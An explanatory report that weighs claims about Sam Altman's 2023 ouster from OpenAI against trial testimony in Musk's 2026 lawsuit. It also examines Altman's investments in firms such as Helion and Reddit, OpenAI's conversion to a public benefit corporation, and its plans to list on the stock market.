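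The memo went to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Sutskever could not recall any discussion with other directors about talking to the people named in these stories. He had suggested some witnesses in the memo but did not know whether anyone had followed up. The Journal published the story in March 2025, adding that the company's top lawyer denied having said what Altman attributed to him. Hagey may have got that denial from Kwon or from a document. If she got it from Murati or the memo, the claim rested on one witness, even though a chief scientist, three directors and a newspaper appeared to support it.

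Other parts of the memo relied on information passed through even more people. Its statement that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour came from Murati, who was recounting a conversation with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He told Eddy he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he said he had learned no facts that changed his view.

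Murati's deposition, which the jury watched on May 6, 2026, gave the GPT-4 Turbo claim stronger support because she could testify directly to what Altman had told her and to what Kwon said when she checked. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She called the difference between the two men's accounts "misalignment", which leaves more room for an honest mistake than Sutskever's heading did.

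She also said that she had made sure the model went through the panel. If so, Altman's statement did not prevent the review, and Mowshowitz was wrong to conclude from the excerpt that OpenAI had skipped it. Molo made the same assumption at the trial. He asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, to suppose that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without review and had falsely said it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but Molo still had to prove that it had occurred.

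The sworn evidence supports the claim that Altman made a false statement to a senior executive about legal advice. Calling it a lie would require knowing what Kwon had told him beforehand.

### The New Yorker's documents

In April 2026, a few weeks before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. According to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled. The deposition lists the memo about Altman as 52 pages long. Sutskever had sent the board a similar memo about Brockman, which might account for the remaining pages.

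The magazine thus confirmed from documents what Hagey had described a year earlier. Its larger addition was a second set of documents, more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, took while at OpenAI (Tech Brew describes both sets). Amodei left well before the events of 2023, so he cannot have been repeating Murati's complaints. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

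Amodei, however, had his own quarrel with OpenAI's leaders. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing. Sutskever testified that, overall, he felt the demands were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright. By this account, Altman's fault was being evasive with an ambitious colleague, which is closer to the later complaint about Pachocki than to the alleged falsehoods about safety review.

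### The witnesses in Oakland

Musk's suit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity Musk had helped fund. The dispute was about OpenAI's purpose, but it produced a lot of testimony about the board because Musk's lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's honesty.

Murati said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he created chaos and was at times deceptive. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). This matches her 2024 statement that she fought the firing, and it makes her criticism harder to dismiss as an attempt to get his job. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought the exhibits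 mostly confused Murati's story. In one, Altman, by then out of his job, texts Murati to ask whether things are going well or badly, although she had helped to supply the case against him. She replies, "Sam this is very bad."

Toner testified by video that Sutskever had started the process by confiding his concerns to her. She said the board acted on a pattern of behavior that involved Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She repeated that she had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, but Robertson and Lopatto noted that this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board being ill-informed. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, remembered a stronger reaction and said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that nobody had communicated with it.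 Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her description of the reaction deserves somewhat less weight. Still, both former directors have now testified under oath that the board was not told about the launch beforehand.

McCauley, also on video, described "repeated crisis events" arising from Altman's behaviour and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said the board had heard that others in the company were copying his dishonesty. This is hearsay, but it helps explain why the directors treated a series of management complaints as urgent.

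Sutskever appeared in person on May 11 and again confirmed the memo. He called the firing a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, and said he later backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction.

Altman testified the next day. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to Wang's report, and he attributed part of the trouble to "misunderstandings". He was unaware of some of the specific accusations. When Molo asked him whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying".

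Altman's main defence concerned his intentions, where the evidence against him is weakest. He could have told Murati something untrue about Kwon's advice, and left the board to learn of ChatGPT from Twitter, without meaning to deceive anyone. But an innocent explanation for every incident becomes harder to believe as the incidents add up, which was more or less the directors' argument from the start. That argument depends on the incidents having separate witnesses, however, and Sutskever's deposition showed that many of the incidents in the memo had come through Murati.

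### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue and filed in 2024, but the jurors found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case. She said there was enough evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

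Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended on the statute of limitations, before the jurors could weigh the merits. They therefore never had to decide whether they believed Altman or his former colleagues. A verdict on the merits might not have settled that question either, because the claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity and Musk's donations. A jury could have decided those claims for either side without ruling on what Altman told his directors in 2022 and 2023.

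### The excerpt's claims, one by one

The testimony gave the least support to the claims about GPT-4's safety reviews. According to Windows Central, the excerpt describes an independent director learning of the test in India from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Minutes and the panel's records could settle much of this, as well as the claim about the three enhancements.

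In the table, "confirmed under oath" means that someone with direct knowledge swore to the main point of the claim. "Supported second-hand" covers unsworn accounts and sworn accounts based on what someone else said.

| Claim in the excerpt | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever sent the independent directors a file on Altman, built largely on Murati's screenshots | Confirmed under oath | Sutskever |
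| He had been waiting for a board that would replace Altman | Confirmed under oath | Sutskever, who had considered it for at least a year |
| He expected employees to cheer the firing | Disputed | Sutskever denied it under oath |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | Confirmed under oath | Murati; what Kwon first told Altman is unknown |
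| Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch | Confirmed under oath | Toner and Zilis |
| Altman made conflicting promises to Sutskever and Pachocki | Confirmed under oath | Sutskever, in general terms; the months of lost work are untested |
| Altman told Sutskever, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Supported second-hand | Toner's 2024 interview and earlier press reports; Altman's side denied any manipulation |
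| Altman brought the head of human resources to meetings with Murati after she criticised him | Supported second-hand | Sutskever's memo, from Murati; he did not ask the head of human resources |
| Altman told the board that the panel had approved three GPT-4 enhancements, when it had approved one | Supported second-hand | Toner's 2024 interview, which made the charge without these details |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval | Supported second-hand | Kokotajlo, in The New York Times |
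| Altman knew of the Indian test and did not tell the directors | Untested | The excerpt's unnamed sources |

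## Altman's private investments, OpenAI's financing and its change of legal form

A conflict of interest exists when someone who makes a decision on another's behalf stands to gain personally from it, even if they do nothing wrong. A chief executive who owns shares in a supplier may choose that supplier because it is the best one, but the directors can't judge the choice unless they know about the shares.

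Altman could have had a financial interest in OpenAI's business by owning part of the company, a vehicle that carried its name, or firms that traded with it. His statement that he had no equity in OpenAI addresses only the first possibility. His lack of equity arguably makes his stakes in trading partners more of a worry, because if OpenAI overpaid a supplier he partly owned, he would have no loss on OpenAI shares to offset some of his gain. Republican state attorneys general made a similar argument to the SEC in May 2026, writing that his personal interests had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". The quotation comes from Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a repost of a Journal article.

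### The June 2024 investigation

In the June 2024 Journal article "The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich", Berber Jin, Tom Dotan and Hagey found that Altman had stakes in more than 400 companies and put the value of his holdings at $2.8 billion or more. His salary was about $65,000, according to Quartz's summary of the article. He had also pledged start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit from JPMorgan and used the money to invest in more companies. Borrowing against shares gives the borrower an extra reason to care about their price, since the lender can usually ask for more collateral when it falls.

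The new material was the total value, the borrowing and the list of portfolio companies that were doing business with OpenAI or in talks to do so. Mascarenhas had already put the number of companies at about 400.

The $2.8 billion is a minimum value for Altman's holdings. It does not subtract any debts, and it includes no OpenAI shares. Much of it is based on the prices investors last paid for stakes in private companies, and Altman could not necessarily have sold at those prices. The figure is also a poor measure of the size of his conflicts of interest, because most of the 400 companies had no known dealings with OpenAI.

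A better figure for that purpose came out at the Musk trial, where Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and the value of Altman's stake in each at the end of 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that the largest stakes were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Together they come to about $2.6 billion. The list supports the 2024 article's central claim that a large part of Altman's fortune was in companies with commercial ties to OpenAI.

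Altman's stake in Reddit poses a more serious conflict of interest than his stake in the chip maker Cerebras, even though Cerebras has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI. His Cerebras stake was worth $3.2 million, a small part of his wealth. On Reddit's first day of trading in 2024, his holding in it had a value of over $600 million, and the share price rose 13% that May when Reddit announced that it would license its content to OpenAI. If he still held a stake of about that size, he gained roughly $80 million on paper.

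Molo told Altman that he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the Reddit negotiations. Altman replied that others had been in the room and that the board had kept final approval, which he called "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". According to GeekWire, he also said that the $200 million deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. This is a reasonable defence against a charge of concealment, but the arrangement he described is closer to supervised participation than to recusal, which normally means staying out of the negotiation.

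OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in the company's reply to the 2024 article that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments", and that an audit committee of independent directors reviewed potential conflicts. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published the details of the policies. Taylor was also speaking for the board that took over after the firing. Some of the directors who voted to remove Altman had felt that, without proper disclosures, they couldn't tell how he might profit from deals he made for OpenAI. Altman may well have disclosed more to the second board than to the first.

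### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched the Startup Fund in 2021 and marketed it much like a company's in-house investment arm, but Altman legally owned the fund, raised its money and made its investment decisions. According to NDTV, the fund was investing $175 million from OpenAI partners such as Microsoft, and OpenAI had put in none of its own money. Its investments included Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the language-learning app Speak.

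After Axios reported the fund's ownership in February 2024, OpenAI changed it. A filing dated March 29 gave control to Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021. The original set-up had lasted about three years. OpenAI called it "a temporary arrangement" that had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam", Quartz reported.

Toner objected that Altman had not told the directors he owned the fund while he presented himself as "an independent board member with no financial interest in the company". If OpenAI's explanation is right, he controlled the fund but had no share of its profits, which weakens her complaint about a financial interest. Her complaint about disclosure is valid either way. A general partner decides which start-ups get money and an association with OpenAI, and directors responsible for OpenAI's name would want to know who was making those decisions.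 Altman's ownership also meant that if the board dismissed him from OpenAI, he would still own the OpenAI Startup Fund on paper.

According to the notes to Hagey's interview on Keen On America, Altman's ownership of the fund was "a significant factor" in the distrust that led to his firing. Owning the fund gave him no part of OpenAI, so it doesn't disprove his public claim to have no equity in the company, though the notes contrast the two as if it did.

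### Helion

Helion wants to generate electricity by nuclear fusion, which no company has yet done commercially. It has no revenue. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and put $375 million into a $500 million funding round in 2021. He confirmed in court that he owns roughly a third of the company.

In April 2026 the Journal reported that Altman had asked OpenAI to lead a new funding round for Helion. Jin and Kate Clark wrote the article, and Hagey has no byline on it. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises the terms. Helion was running short of cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate the technology. Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a round of about $1 billion, valuing Helion at around $35 billion. Investors had last valued it at $5.4 billion, in January 2025.

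According to the court documents, Altman's stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025, close to 31% of $5.4 billion. The table applies that share to the later prices and ignores the small dilution from new shares.

| Price | Value of Helion | Altman's stake at 31% |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 funding round | $5.4 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Round that Helion was seeking in April 2026 | $15 billion | about $4.6 billion |
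| Round that Altman proposed to OpenAI | $35 billion | about $10.7 billion |

Under the proposal, OpenAI would have paid $500 million for a little over 1% of Helion, and Altman's stake would have gained about $9 billion on paper, though he couldn't have sold the whole stake at that price. The price might have been fair if Helion's technology was about to work, but the OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that it would. Some stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

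OpenAI declined to invest in Helion, so in that respect its safeguards held. But it signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, equivalent to about 25 Hoover Dams. In March, Axios had reported talks in which OpenAI would start with 12.5% of Helion's output and reach 5 gigawatts by 2030, according to Business Today (2026). OpenAI has received no electricity so far, and a right to buy power from plants that don't exist costs it little if Helion fails. The contract is already useful to Helion, which has cited it to prospective investors. Helion was then seeking $250 million in a round that Thrive Capital, a firm close to Altman, was expected to lead. The round would nearly triple the value of Altman's stake.

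Altman has said repeatedly that he recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what this covered, he said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms," which does not include suggesting the deal. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. According to the April 2026 article, he proposed the investment and also asked SoftBank to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI.

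The 2022 request also supports Altman's side, since it shows that he told OpenAI's board about Helion a year before the firing. When the directors complained that they knew too little about his investments, they must have meant his other investments or the size of his stake in Helion.

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 so that Helion and OpenAI could explore a partnership. He said he would keep his financial interest in Helion but stay out of the negotiations. Two other proposals in the Journal's article involve similar possible conflicts of interest. In the summer of 2025 he approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office had already invested, about OpenAI buying it or taking a controlling stake. In January 2026 OpenAI announced its backing for Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up that he helped to found. He owns no equity in Merge Labs but sits on its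 board, so any conflict would come from divided loyalties.

### The letter from Congress

James Comer (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on May 8. He said the committee was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of other companies in which they hold an interest. He asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee by May 22, and for every document since 2015 about the audit committee or the company's conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers, which the public has never seen.

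Comer took the $500 million and $35 billion figures and the account of nervous employees from the Journal's April article, which he cited in his footnotes, so his letter is not separate evidence about Helion. He also went further than the Journal, writing that the board had asked Altman to step down because it knew so little about his investments. The Journal had described that as one contributing worry.

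Citing the trial, Comer noted that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. When Altman recuses himself, the next most senior person may therefore have a related interest.

The attorneys general wrote to the SEC at about the same time, asking it to examine Altman's conflicts before OpenAI sold shares to the public. Reuters named ten of them, all Republicans, including the six the Journal named. Comer had earlier supported Musk's work on cutting government, and Musk owns a competitor of OpenAI, so politics may explain part of the timing. It doesn't affect the figures, which Altman largely confirmed under oath. Taylor, also under oath, called Altman "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies.

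### The trillions for chips

Altman's interests in fusion and chips both stem from OpenAI's need for computing power and the electricity to run it. The Journal reported in February 2024 that his chip project could cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion, roughly nine to thirteen times the chip industry's worldwide sales of about $527 billion in 2023.

Many readers took the disputed figure to be the amount Altman was trying to raise for OpenAI. The Information responded that it represented what all the participants together would have to spend over many years, including on chip factories and on land and power for data centres.

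OpenAI's later commitments make the story look less fanciful than it did in 2024, though they don't confirm it. In November 2025 Altman wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, so the Journal was right that he was thinking in trillions. The total is between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the amount the Journal reported, and most of it pays for data centres and computing that other companies supply, whereas the 2024 plan was to build factories.

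OpenAI had just told investors to expect about $20 billion in annualised revenue, which was too little to pay such sums out of income. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to OpenAI of "circular spending arrangements", in which suppliers and customers finance one another, and suspected it of preparing to ask for government guarantees. OpenAI needed more outside capital than it could easily raise under its old legal form.

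### The change of legal form

Until 2025, the charity controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm, and investors' returns were capped. Hays (2024) reported that Altman told employees in September 2024 that the structure would change the following year. The plan that followed would have let the business buy its way out of the charity's control. Goldman (2025) reported in April that more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in.

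OpenAI partly backed down on May 5, 2025, when Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control. The decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Fortune (2025) reported that Taylor would not say how much of it the charity would own. The size of the stake mattered because a charity can keep the power to choose directors while most of the profit goes to others.

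In October, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company and Microsoft 27%, with the rest going to employees and other investors. Microsoft's share was worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of roughly $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation's control therefore depends on special legal rights, not the size of its holding. It also now owns ordinary shares that rise and fall with everyone else's, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI converts to public benefit corporation, clearing way for future IPO* (2025) explains. Previously, any profit above the investors' limit would have gone to the charity, so it has given up a lot if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders hoped.

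Hagey and Jin's article of October 28, 2025 described how OpenAI won approval for its restructuring. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was ready to sue to stop it. Altman called him, said he wanted OpenAI to remain in California, and promised that the company would neither leave nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan. For months before the call, OpenAI had stressed its importance to the state's economy, which the reporters took as a hint about what California stood to lose. Bonta obtained guarantees about the independence of the nonprofit's board and at least three weeks' notice of major changes to the new company's structure or mission.

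Much of this is on the record. Altman posted about his talk with Bonta on the day the deal closed, and the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27 states that the nonprofit keeps control of the new corporation. The article adds the sequence of events and the pressure, including the lawsuit that Bonta never filed, relying on people familiar with the discussions for both. The promise to stay in California was probably a smaller concession than it sounds, because moving would have been disruptive and might not have freed the charity's assets from Bonta's supervision.

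### Whether the mixed structure was unstable

When Hagey's book came out, the notes to her podcast interview called OpenAI's combination of charity and business "seemingly irresolvable". That was too pessimistic, since OpenAI reached a settlement five months later, but the structure she had described did not survive. Investors' returns are no longer capped, and the charity kept control but took a minority stake. Hagey seems to have been right that the old arrangement could not last while OpenAI needed so much capital. Under the new one, directors must still serve both the mission and shareholders, and no public dispute has yet forced them to choose.

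A stock-market listing would be a harder test, because the directors would also have to consider the interests of public shareholders. Hagey and Jin reported in October 2025 that a listing could come as soon as 2027. OpenAI later hoped to list sooner. It filed confidentially in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

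OpenAI then sought private funding before listing. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September investors were offering to value the company at $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. Demand fell short. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December 1 OpenAI had cut the amount it was seeking from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion and moved the listing to the first half of 2027. It had raised about $11 billion by then. The new listing date matches the one Hagey and Jin's sources had originally given.

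None of this shows that charitable control is deterring investors. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) points instead to operating losses nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Even the reduced target valuation is about two and a half times OpenAI's value at the restructuring, so investors have tolerated the Foundation's control so far.

The listing should also settle some questions about Altman's own money. A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose significant transactions with firms in which its executives have a material interest. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, but it must publish a registration statement before it can sell any stock.
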